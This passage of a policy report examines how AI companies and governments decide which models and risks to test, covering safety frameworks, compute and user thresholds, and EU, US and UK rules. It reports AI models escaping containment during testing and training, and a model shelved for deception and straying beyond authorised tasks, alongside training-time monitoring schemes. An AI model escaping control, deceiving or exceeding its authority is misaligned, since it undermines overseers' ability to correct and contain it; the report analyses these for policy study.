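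This is close to the severity-first rule in the United Nations principles, with the requirement that a harm be at least plausible. The measurement condition is different because it concerns the test rather than the harm. OpenAI puts some risks it can't yet measure well on a separate research list, where staff work on better tests. That is a reasonable use of testers' time, but a risk can get less attention because it is hard to measure.

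Companies can disagree about the same risk. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked risks in 2025 because it didn't meet the conditions. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks with thresholds | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Known and novel biological or chemical weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and misalignment |
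| New model | Every frontier model meant for outside release | Extra risk analysis if it is significantly more capable than all those already analysed | Assessment before the first outside release |
| Changed model | Unexpectedly large gain in ability, or new conditions such as open weights | Same rule as for a new model | Gain large enough to undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk |
| Internal use | Agents that substantially advance the frontier | Models with significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research | High-risk use of models that reach the research or misalignment thresholds |
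| Number of users | Not a trigger | Not a trigger | Not a trigger, but a small trusted group may justify an exemption |

Anthropic's triggers determine when it must publish a risk analysis, including test results, so it may test more often than the table suggests. It also publishes a general risk report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones.

### How large a change calls for new tests?

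None of the three companies gives a number for how much better a model must be before it needs new tests. OpenAI first considers whether a release could plausibly reach a threshold that its existing safeguards don't cover. It normally requires nothing extra when staff make a smaller or specialised copy of a model that was below its "High" threshold, unless they have reason to expect a significant gain.

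Google DeepMind compares a new version with the last one that had a full assessment. This matters when a company releases many small updates. Suppose each update adds 4 points to a model's score and a gain of 10 points calls for a new assessment. The third update is 12 points ahead of the last assessed version, so it gets a full assessment. If staff compared each update only with the one before it, the gain would always be 4 points and no update would be assessed.

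To find such gains with less testing, Google DeepMind looks at a version's size, origin and general test scores after each round of later training, and may run a lighter set of danger tests. It also sets alert thresholds below the dangerous level, so that staff are warned if a model might reach that level before its next full assessment. OpenAI similarly runs automated tests on every covered model. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, can then ask for a "deep dive" such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study.

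Anthropic used to test on a fixed schedule. In 2024 it finished one round three days after its three-month deadline. The extra days gave staff time to draw out more of the model's ability, according to Anthropic (2026), but some tests still lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. The company extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. A longer interval allows better tests but leaves more time for a model to change unnoticed.

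OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document for meeting legal requirements, includes a check every six months on whether to update the risk report for the company's most capable models. OpenAI can skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. This saves effort on a model that is about to be replaced, but if the release is delayed, people keep using the old model without an updated risk report.

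### Where reach comes in

None of the three main frameworks would require a new assessment just because a model grew from one million users to a hundred million. Reach matters more once a company has found a dangerous ability. Google DeepMind then considers the scope of the release, among other things, when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It may also skip the full assessment for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers.

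Anthropic comes closest to counting use. Its sabotage threshold depends partly on whether people rely heavily on an AI system and give it extensive access to sensitive assets. That description could fit a few hundred engineers at an AI company but not a hundred million people asking for recipes. Under its legal framework, OpenAI may also update a risk report if the way people use a model materially increases the risk.

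These rules leave out many of the harms discussed so far. The health app with ten expected deaths among a million users would fall far short of OpenAI's "thousands", and short of the legal framework's lower bar of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The housing-benefits chatbot, with 530 people harmed, would fall far short of both. OpenAI says it handles less severe risks through other safety work, and its studies of suicidal users and replayed conversations are examples. But no published rule determines which of these harms staff must test for before a launch.

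### Sorting a large range of products

A company with hundreds of AI products needs a way to find the few that could seriously harm someone, including those built on a model that has already passed its safety tests. Microsoft does this partly by requiring staff to tell its Office of Responsible AI about any planned use that could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. Microsoft calls these sensitive uses, and its reviewers then advise the product team on what to change or test.

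The hospital triage tool would qualify under the second condition, and the housing-benefits chatbot probably under the first. Neither would need an unusually capable model to qualify. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) counted more than 900 submissions since 2019, including 300 in 2023, or about six a week. The triggers therefore produce a manageable number of cases for a company of that size, but the count excludes any harmful products that never reached the reviewers.

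Microsoft's red team looks for faults in the products themselves. In *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues draw on more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, and recommend identifying the harm a product could do before choosing the attacks. The same language model might help one customer write stories and another summarise patients' records. The second use is much riskier, but a test of the model alone would give the same result for both.

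Some of the faults found in testing were outside the model. In one video-processing product, an outdated software component let an attacker reach the company's internal systems. Testing only the model's answers would have missed this fault.

### Starting from the attacker

Computer security teams have long chosen tests by likely harm, a practice called threat modelling. Before an exercise, the team works out who might attack, what they would want and how they could get it, and then imitates those attackers. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red teams should do the same, estimating before they start how valuable each part of a system is and how likely someone is to exploit it. This applies the expected-harm calculation to the parts of one product.

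One review covered 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on traditional red-teaming. None of the AI papers reported the planning stage, and none of the traditional ones reported an attack on an AI component. But an attacker who wants a bank's customer data will go through the chatbot or the database, whichever is easier.

OpenAI uses a threat model to decide what to test for biological risk. It divides making a biological weapon into five stages, from idea to release, and has experts write questions about the sensitive information needed at each stage. Staff can then see at which stage a model would help most, which they couldn't tell from a single score for biology knowledge.

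Threat modelling works less well when there is no attacker. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that traditional security teams mainly worry about harm to organisations, and recommend bringing in psychologists or sociologists when a test covers harm to people. A team that ranked a chatbot's functions by their value to the business could easily put payments above conversations with suicidal teenagers. Sinha and colleagues wrote a position paper and didn't compare the faults found with and without a threat model, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

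Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, would begin even earlier, before there is a system to test. Their red team would first ask whether the problem needs AI at all and what the system must never be allowed to do. It would then return at each later stage, from design and data to retirement. They argue that testing only finished models misses the chance to question the assumptions behind them. A full review at every stage would take a lot of staff time, but the first questions need only a meeting. If a company drops a bad idea at that point, it won't have to test it later.

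### How well do companies rank severe and probable risks?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

To rank severe and probable risks consistently, a company needs a risk tolerance, which is the greatest combination of probability and severity it will accept. Every company scored below 25% on defining one. Many wrote of "severe" or "acceptable" risk without saying how to measure it. Most also scored close to zero on plans for discovering risks that weren't already on their lists, so a new kind of harm could be severe and probable yet go untested.

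The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do better or worse in practice. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since published new versions of their commitments. OpenAI now says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but it hasn't published a numerical limit on the probability it would accept for each.

Immature science explains only part of the low scores. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it matched the best practice of any competitor on every criterion. It would score only 39% in risk analysis, where the science is young. In governance, meaning who decides and who checks the decision, it would score 75%, while the median company scores 20%. Companies could close much of that governance gap without any new science.

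### Harm before anyone outside has access

This planning could come too late if staff wait until a model is nearly ready for release. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing, Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." He expected a clever model with bad aims to cause harm during training or internal tests. Axios reported his comments in July 2026, along with calls from other testers to start testing during training.

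A later statement by OpenAI supports him. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company tested the safeguards used on its public products and concluded that they would have prevented the break-in. If so, the lack of those safeguards made the models more dangerous inside the company, although far fewer people had access to them there.

*OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports another escape in September, when a model in training used a fault in the network settings to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

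Test results can also change what happens inside a company long before a launch. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra, a model still in development, had done so well in tests that the company couldn't rule out a rating of "Critical", its highest for hacking ability. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating, which no earlier OpenAI model had received. If OpenAI had run those tests only in the week before release, staff would have been using the model for weeks under weaker controls.

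Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI should halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a narrower halt, with a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models intended for release and a longer hold on its largest planned run. Work on Astra that met the new requirements could continue. OpenAI may regard those requirements as the missing safeguards, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it followed its rule or softened it.

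Early testing diverts resources from other work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models during training and tests adds about 20% to the computing those models use. To limit the extra computing, simple detectors check every token a model produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which are slower and use more computing. This is another screening test, so the investigators don't examine anything the detectors miss.

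Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier tests, tighter isolation and monitoring all help but don't solve the underlying problem, because it is hard to securely contain something much smarter than its builders. That is a reason to test models before they become that capable, while a failed test is still unlikely to hurt anyone.

Earlier testing makes more sense for some risks than for others. A model in training can already attack a computer network, but it can't yet give a member of the public bad medical advice. Google DeepMind similarly requires safeguards against misuse by outsiders only before an outside release, while its rules on models that might act against their developers also cover high-risk internal use. A tester with limited time could look for sabotage and escape during training and leave most tests of how the public will use a product until there is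 a product to test.

### Which tests can wait until after release?

Some risks are easier to study once people are using the model. OpenAI thinks this is true of many kinds of manipulation, such as campaigns to influence an election, and relies mainly on monitoring after release to catch them. A company can also release a product to a small group and watch for problems before offering it to everyone.

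A limited release is itself a test, and some of the harm it causes falls on early users. Suppose a fault harms one user in 1,000. By the rule of three, a company needs about 3,000 users for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and on average three of them will be harmed. With a rarer fault, the trial takes longer but harms about the same number of people. If the fault harms one user in 100,000, the company needs about 300,000 users, and on average three will again be harmed.

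For the budgeting app, three victims would mean £150 in losses, which the company could refund and which is far less than weeks of expert testing would cost. For a fault that kills, three victims would mean three deaths. A company that notices the first case and stops immediately can have fewer victims, while one whose monitoring catches only half the cases will have about six for the same confidence. A limited release therefore suits harms that are mild, visible and reversible. It is a poor way to look for rare catastrophes because the first case may already be catastrophic.

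Developers can't use this kind of caution with downloadable weights, because they can't recall the weights or make anyone install a fix. OpenAI says publishing a model's weights can call for new tests even if the model hasn't changed, and that its testers should then consider what an attacker could achieve by retraining it. A company can leave some questions open when it releases a hosted chatbot, because it can correct the chatbot later, but it has to answer them before it releases open weights.

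### Choosing the first users

A company can also reduce its uncertainty about users by choosing who gets access. In April 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for a general release and gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws but a less clear gain in its ability to find them. Hacking isn't one of the four thresholds in Anthropic's current policy, so a company's decisions can be stricter than its framework requires.

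OpenAI did something similar in November with GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that a small group of vetted customers got it first, and that the other approved security customers were due to get it within weeks. All the approved customers got the previous, less capable model on the same day.

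Restricting access changes what testers need to find out. Instead of considering what any of millions of strangers might attempt with a public release, they can ask who the fifty vetted organisations with access are, what they plan to do, and whether somebody could steal their accounts. The developer can write the answers into a contract, call a customer whose use looks odd, and cut off one who breaks the rules. This counts as a type of safeguard under OpenAI's framework, where the company argues that the people with access won't cause the harm even though the model could.

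Most of the people at risk are still unidentified. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser and to help build working attacks on 948 flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet. Restricting access to vetted customers makes a leak of such an attack less likely, but if a customer did leak one, anyone who uses that software could be a victim.

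The restriction also keeps out people who would have used the model well. According to Axios, OpenAI acknowledges that limiting Astra's hacking abilities will block some legitimate work by businesses and public agencies to fix their systems. A small hospital may need that help more than a large software company does, but be less likely to get onto the list. Vetting also takes staff time, so restricted access works best as a way to gain time for testing and repairs, and is harder to defend if the company doesn't use that time.

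### When a test stops a launch

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

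This test was clearly worth running, because without it OpenAI would presumably have gone ahead with the launch. The company gave up at least several weeks of sales of a new model to avoid whatever harm the old one would have done. Nobody can measure that harm now, so the case can't show that the decision was worth the lost sales. But it does show that a developer will sometimes act on its own bad results, even with a launch date set and competitors close behind.

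The policy behind the decision seems to have lasted beyond one model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes separate protections for research, internal use and public release. IT之家 reports that OpenAI now requires a "safety case" (a structured argument with evidence that a model is safe) throughout training, and accepts that this will slow its releases.

### Should developers set their own priorities?

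The companies that decide which risks deserve testing also lose money when a test delays a launch. Their frameworks give them wide discretion. OpenAI's own advisory group decides whether an ambiguous release needs testing, Anthropic decides whether a model is "significantly" more capable, and Google DeepMind decides which outside releases are low-risk. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the addition of lower warning levels but criticises the company for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

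A company can also change its rules. Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow those recommendations if other companies don't.

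Anthropic replies that if a careful company stopped alone, careless ones might set the pace for everyone. It also says that nobody can yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The second point is persuasive, because when Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6, ruling out that the model had crossed one of its thresholds took more subjective judgement than the company would have liked, and an outside body would have faced the same difficulty. The first point explains why a company might keep going despite a risk, but it gives no reason to look for the risk less carefully or to keep the choice of tests private.

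Developers have a stronger argument about timing, because only they can watch a model throughout its training. Events this summer and autumn suggest that some of the most urgent tests should happen during that period. OpenAI's vice-president of research, Amelia Glaese, told reporters that the company's requirements vary with the level of risk, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An outsider who arrives a week before launch is too late to adjust anything during training.

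But a company could run the tests itself while outsiders set some of the priorities, pick a few tests at random or check the reasons for leaving a risk out. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction by promising outside reviews of some risk reports, by reviewers who have no financial interest in the company and are free to criticise it in public. A review is compulsory only if the report leaves out important information and covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold, or if the company's oversight trust asks for one. Anthropic mostly judges for itself whether a report meets the first condition.

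Anthropic thinks that in an ideal system, third parties would probably decide which developers must make a case for their models' safety and whether that case is good enough.

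## How do governments choose which systems to examine?

Governments usually know less about a new model than its developer does, and they may have to choose before anyone outside the company has used it. That makes expected harm hard to estimate, so most selection rules rely on something easier to find out, such as how capable the model is likely to be, how much computing went into training it, how much money the company makes, how many people use the model or what they use it for.

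The rules also differ in who tests the models. The UK's AI Security Institute chooses models for its own staff to test. Most laws instead require certain companies to assess their own models and report on them, and officials might never test those models.

### The most capable models

In its first year, AISI focused on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones at general tasks. It used training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, as a rough sign of ability. It acknowledged that this could miss other risky systems and said it wanted a better way to spot worrying jumps in ability.

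Governments have good reason to test the leading models first. Earlier test results are least informative about these models. Downloadable models have also been only months behind them at hacking, so testing a leading model helps a government learn what strangers may soon be running on their own machines.

The argument is weaker for harms that don't require a highly capable system. A mediocre chatbot can give a suicidal teenager bad advice, and a more capable one might give better advice.

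AISI also described a more sophisticated approach, in which testers would re-examine a released model when its developer added a tool such as web search or let customers retrain it, or when outsiders found a way to make it more capable. This last case is easy to overlook because new software from others can make an old model more dangerous without the developer changing anything.

The AI Security Institute chooses which risks to study as well as which models to examine. *Our Research Agenda* lists several factors in choosing risks: whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI makes it much worse, and whether a government body is best placed to work on solutions. The agenda's research areas include cyberattacks, dangerous science, other crime, AI systems that escape control, manipulation, and the effects of widespread AI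 use on society. The last two leave some room for studying popular products that aren't at the frontier.

The factor about government's role makes sense when testers are scarce. A charity can open a dozen accounts and check a chatbot's parental controls, as Common Sense Media did, but it can't ask an intelligence agency how real attackers work.

In the United States, CAISI's choices depend partly on its agreements with companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which promised access to "major new models" before and after release. These agreements didn't cover every leading developer or provide for publishing the results. CAISI can examine downloadable models without an agreement, and in September 2025 it published an evaluation of several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

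### A classified test of hacking ability

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It tells agencies to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking ability and set a threshold on it. A model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic spying and protects military networks, decides which models qualify.

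The rest is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and the two can choose those partners together. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence for new models.

Thirty days is about 21 working days, which is close to the 20 that the EU's code of practice describes as appropriate and far more than the three that AISI had with Claude Opus 4.6. But the order sets 30 days as a maximum and sets no minimum.

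This rule measures ability directly, so it can catch a model that is unusually good at hacking for its size. Its scope is narrow, so it would miss a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon. Someone also has to run the benchmark before anyone knows whether the rule covers a model. The benchmark is therefore, in effect, another screening test, and it screens only the models that developers bring forward.

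The White House met its 1 August deadline for the framework for implementing the order. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for its publication. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had previewed it with selected technology companies but largely left out smaller and open-source developers.

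Governments have some reason to keep the test itself secret, since a developer that knew the tasks could train a model to pass or fail them, but they have less reason to keep the general criteria secret. A government could say, for example, that it wants to examine any model able to break into a well-defended company network without human help, and still keep the practice network secret. A small developer would then have some idea whether to come forward.

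The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and don't depend on AI companies for money. The paper also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. An extra assessor would take time, but the proposal seems reasonable for a decision that outsiders can't check.

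The Semafor column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* replies that the government has little to hide yet because the science is so young. It argues that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on what is coming, and that some of what the government learns about attack and defence should stay private. That may describe the framework's purpose fairly, but a head start for the government is of limited help to a hospital that needs to know whether anyone has tested the model it is about to buy.

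The same article cites a Politico report that the reviews would cover only the top products of US developers and exempt cheaper ones. The Congressional Research Service says there could be further gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. It also says the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. Companies may find a voluntary review more attractive when they know the government can require a suspension.

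### Training compute and revenue

The EU AI Act instead presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic (large-scale) risks if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must notify the European Commission and can argue that its model is an exception. If the presumption stands, the provider must assess and reduce those risks.

A common estimate of training compute is

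operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the learned numbers that the model uses for each token. For each one, the computer does about two operations to predict the next token and four to work out how to improve the prediction. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text takes

6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations

This total falls just below the EU's threshold. Training the model on 20 trillion tokens would raise the total to 1.2 × 10^25, above the threshold, although the model is unlikely to be much more dangerous.

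The main advantage of this measure is that a company knows before training begins roughly how much computing it will use, whereas hacking tests have to wait until the model exists. The measure is also fairly easy to calculate and doesn't require agreement about which abilities matter.

American states set the computing threshold ten times higher and also consider company size. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later adjustments. All developers of such models have some duties, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 is similar, takes effect at the same time, and requires large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. None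 of the three laws requires a state agency to test each new model before release.

A developer's revenue indicates whether it can afford the paperwork but is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are, since a start-up with $100 million in revenue could use rented computers to train a model as capable as a larger rival's. California gives small developers fewer duties instead of none, which is a reasonable compromise.

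Training compute becomes a worse guide over time, partly because companies keep spending more on it, so a fixed threshold catches models that are no longer exceptional. In the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's code of practice, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed 5 to 15 providers would have to comply, but warn that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 floating-point operations within a few years. They suggest raising the threshold, adding measures of ability, or giving providers a quick way to show that a model shouldn't be covered.

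Better methods let companies reach a given ability with less computing. If the amount needed fell to a third each year, a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train in 2024 could be matched in 2026 with about 3.3 × 10^24, and the presumption would not cover the new model. A company can also train a small model on a stronger model's answers and get much of its skill cheaply. A fixed threshold can therefore cover too many models to single out the most advanced, while missing newer models with abilities that were worrying two years earlier.

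A shortage of staff makes the first problem worse. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The code's drafters had asked for 100 in that unit. If a thorough examination took three people four weeks, 40 people doing nothing else could complete about 150 a year, but the unit's staff also have to read documents and question companies.

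Computing spent while a model runs weakens the measure further. In AISI's hacking tests, a limit of 50 million tokens let leading models do much longer tasks than a small limit did, without any more training. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so 50 million tokens from the model with 100 billion parameters would take

2 × 10^11 × (5 × 10^7) = 10^19 operations

This is about a millionth of the computing used to train the model, or somewhat more for very long tasks. A customer can therefore change a model's abilities using too little computing to matter for any training threshold.

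Regulators should keep using the measure despite this, because it helps them decide where to look before there is anything to test. But they should follow it with a test of ability that allows a generous token budget, and they shouldn't treat a low number as proof that a model is safe.

### How many people use it

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can also decide that a model below the computing threshold has systemic risk. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, training data, test results and reach. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU's internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The number of registered end users is also a criterion, but the annex sets no threshold for it.

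The presumption depends on how many business customers a system has. A tool for accountants with 10,000 small firms as customers meets it, while a chatbot with 60 million individual users and 2,000 business customers doesn't. The Commission could still act on the basis of the chatbot's individual users, but this wouldn't happen automatically. Röttger and colleagues tried to find a better measure in their reach study.

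Even for the accountants' tool, the presumption covers only impact on the market, and the Commission must still decide whether the model has systemic risk. The Act defines that risk in terms of the abilities of the most advanced models, and the code's drafters want the Commission to enforce the definition that way. But elsewhere the Act lets the Commission classify a model by an equivalent "impact", so it is debatable how far the Commission can rely on reach alone.

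Companies can choose to follow the code of practice as a way to comply once a model has systemic risk. The code treats reach as one of many considerations, and an appendix lists the numbers of business and end users among the factors that can contribute to risk. The code also says that companies should consider current adoption rates when they identify risks. The three developers' own frameworks do less, since none of them calls for retesting a model just because it has become popular.

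The code allows lighter testing in two situations. The first is between full assessments, when companies run quick evaluations, such as automated ones, at points they choose in advance. They can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access or compute used at run time. A company could run an evaluation each time a model's user count doubled, but the code doesn't require this. If the results are worrying, the company must examine the model more broadly or deeply.

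Companies must complete a full assessment before they put the model on the market. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they must repeat it if the reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold or if the way people use the model changes substantially. A general chatbot that became popular as a substitute for a doctor might well meet the second condition.

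In the other situation, a provider doesn't need independent outside evaluators because its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been through the process. According to the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, this comparison rests partly on benchmark scores, and a company can also go without outside evaluators if it can't appoint qualified ones. The first exemption saves effort where earlier results are informative. The second is harder to defend on safety grounds because a shortage of evaluators doesn't make a model safer, although a rule that nobody could follow wouldn't help either.

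An unexceptional model has a good chance of qualifying as similarly safe, since its scores are unlikely to exceed those of the model it resembles. Its popularity would count against it only if the provider or the AI Office thought wide use created a risk that the earlier assessment hadn't covered.

### What people use it for

A third kind of rule selects systems by what they are used for, regardless of the model. The EU's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as education, hiring, policing, migration, courts, critical infrastructure and essential services. It includes emergency patient triage, so the hospital tool from the earlier examples would qualify however simple its model was. It also includes deciding who gets public benefits. It is less clear whether the housing-benefits chatbot would qualify, because it gives advice and an official makes the decision, but wrong advice could still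 stop someone from applying.

These rules aren't in force yet. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives new start dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. For most listed uses, providers will then check their own compliance, so governments usually won't test a system just because its use is on the list.

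The EU AI Act will require public bodies and some companies to send a national authority the results of their fundamental rights assessments, which describe the kinds of people a system may affect. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is collecting comments on a draft template for these assessments until 15 January 2027. With answers in a standard form, an authority could search for, say, every system that affects disabled applicants and inspect a few.

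The US government has a similar rule for its own agencies. Memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, calls AI "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and give people a way to appeal. They had a year to comply or stop using the system, though an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers. The rule doesn't apply to private companies or local governments unless they are working for a federal agency.

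Rules based on how a system is used can cover ordinary technology in sensitive settings, which rules based on capability or computing power miss. But use-based rules depend on someone foreseeing the use. People ask general chatbots about medicines and custody disputes although no hospital or court has adopted these chatbots, and a list of official uses doesn't cover those conversations.

### Two systems and the rules that catch them

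Two hypothetical systems illustrate the gaps in the rules. The first is a consumer chatbot about as capable as the best models of two years ago. Its training took 5 × 10^24 operations, and its developer earns $300 million a year. The chatbot has 60 million monthly users and 2,000 business customers in the EU.

The second is a model with exceptional hacking ability. Its training took 3 × 10^26 operations, its developer earns $20 billion a year, and only fifty vetted organisations can use it, some of them in Europe.

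| Rule | Consumer chatbot | Hacking model |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute's focus on leading models | Unlikely | Yes, if the developer gives access |
| US Executive Order 14409 | No | Probably, if the developer takes part |
| EU computing threshold | No | Yes |
| EU Annex XIII | Possible, if the Commission decides | Already covered |
| California and New York laws | No | Yes |
| EU high-risk list | Only for listed uses | Only for listed uses |
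| US "high-impact" rules | Only for certain decisions by federal agencies | Only for certain decisions by federal agencies |

Nearly every rule based on capability or computing power covers the hacking model, but none automatically covers the chatbot, which may do as much harm. If the chatbot gives seriously harmful advice to one EU user in 100,000 each month, it affects 600 people a month, or 7,200 cases a year. If the hacking model has a 1% chance each year of contributing to an attack that seriously harms 500,000 people, the expected harm is an average of 5,000 people seriously harmed a year.

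A government could still have good reasons to have its own testers examine the hacking model first. The attack would be a sudden catastrophe, and only a few people have the skills and clearance to test for it. Testing the chatbot doesn't require those people, and a consumer agency or a charity could do much of it through ordinary accounts, without the developer's permission. But these rules don't require anyone to test the chatbot.

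Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, may fill part of the gap. It places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including yearly risk assessments and independent audits. The European Commission has said ChatGPT should count as a large search engine under this law, according to iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model*. The invented chatbot has enough users, but to be covered it would also have to work enough like a search engine. A companion app that never searched the web might not be covered, even if its users were more vulnerable.

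Compliance deadlines can also leave a gap. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model released before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply, so an older model that millions of people still use may have longer than a new one with a few hundred users.

### Many small risks

Even a government that fixed these gaps and ranked every system perfectly could leave most of the harm unaddressed. The regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin discuss this problem in *When Risk-Based Regulation Aims Low* (2012). A regulator that spends its time on the largest risks may neglect small ones that add up, and businesses it rates as low-risk may learn that nobody will visit them.

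For example, ten large AI products might each seriously harm 2,000 people a year, and 5,000 small ones might each harm 20. The large products would harm 20,000 people in total and the small ones 100,000. If a regulator has time for 100 inspections and goes down the ranking, it will inspect the ten large products and 90 small ones. Even if each inspection stopped all of a product's harm, this would protect 21,800 people, and the other 98,200 would still be harmed.

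The regulator is already inspecting the 100 worst products, so choosing a different 100 would not help. To do better, it has to learn something from each inspection that also applies to products it never inspects.

A regulator can use random sampling to estimate how many small products have a fault. It could inspect the ten large products and 60 randomly chosen small ones. If 12 of the 60 ignore what users say about their medicines, about a fifth of all small products probably do the same, or about 1,000 products, with a 95% range of roughly 600 to 1,600. If none of the 60 had the fault, the upper limit would be 5%, or 250 products, by the rule of three.

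The regulator could spend its remaining time on a themed inspection, which checks many businesses for one problem. Looking for a single known fault takes much less work than a full examination, and developers can often run the check themselves once someone has published it. Themed inspections have an advantage in AI that they lack in restaurants or factories, because so many AI products share a few underlying models. Correcting a fault in one of those models could reach hundreds of products.

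If the fault causes half the harm in the 1,000 products, correcting it everywhere would protect 10,000 people a year. Inspecting the 60 products and fixing only those would protect 1,200. The sample is worthwhile mainly because the regulator can then order a wider correction, and a regulator without that power would gain much less from it.

Sampling is a good way to address harm that accumulates across many small products, but only where those products fail in similar ways. If 5,000 developers each made a different mistake, a sample would show how much harm there was but not a cheap way to stop it. The regulator also needs a list to sample from. It could start with app stores and the business customers of large model providers, though neither source includes private copies of downloaded models.

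There is less evidence that businesses become careless when they expect no inspection. The threat of an unannounced OSHA inspection didn't seem to make workplaces safer by itself, though random inspections of AI developers might deter carelessness if the regulator announced the programme. A stronger reason for random inspections is that they would reveal faults the ranking had missed.

### What the EU has examined since August

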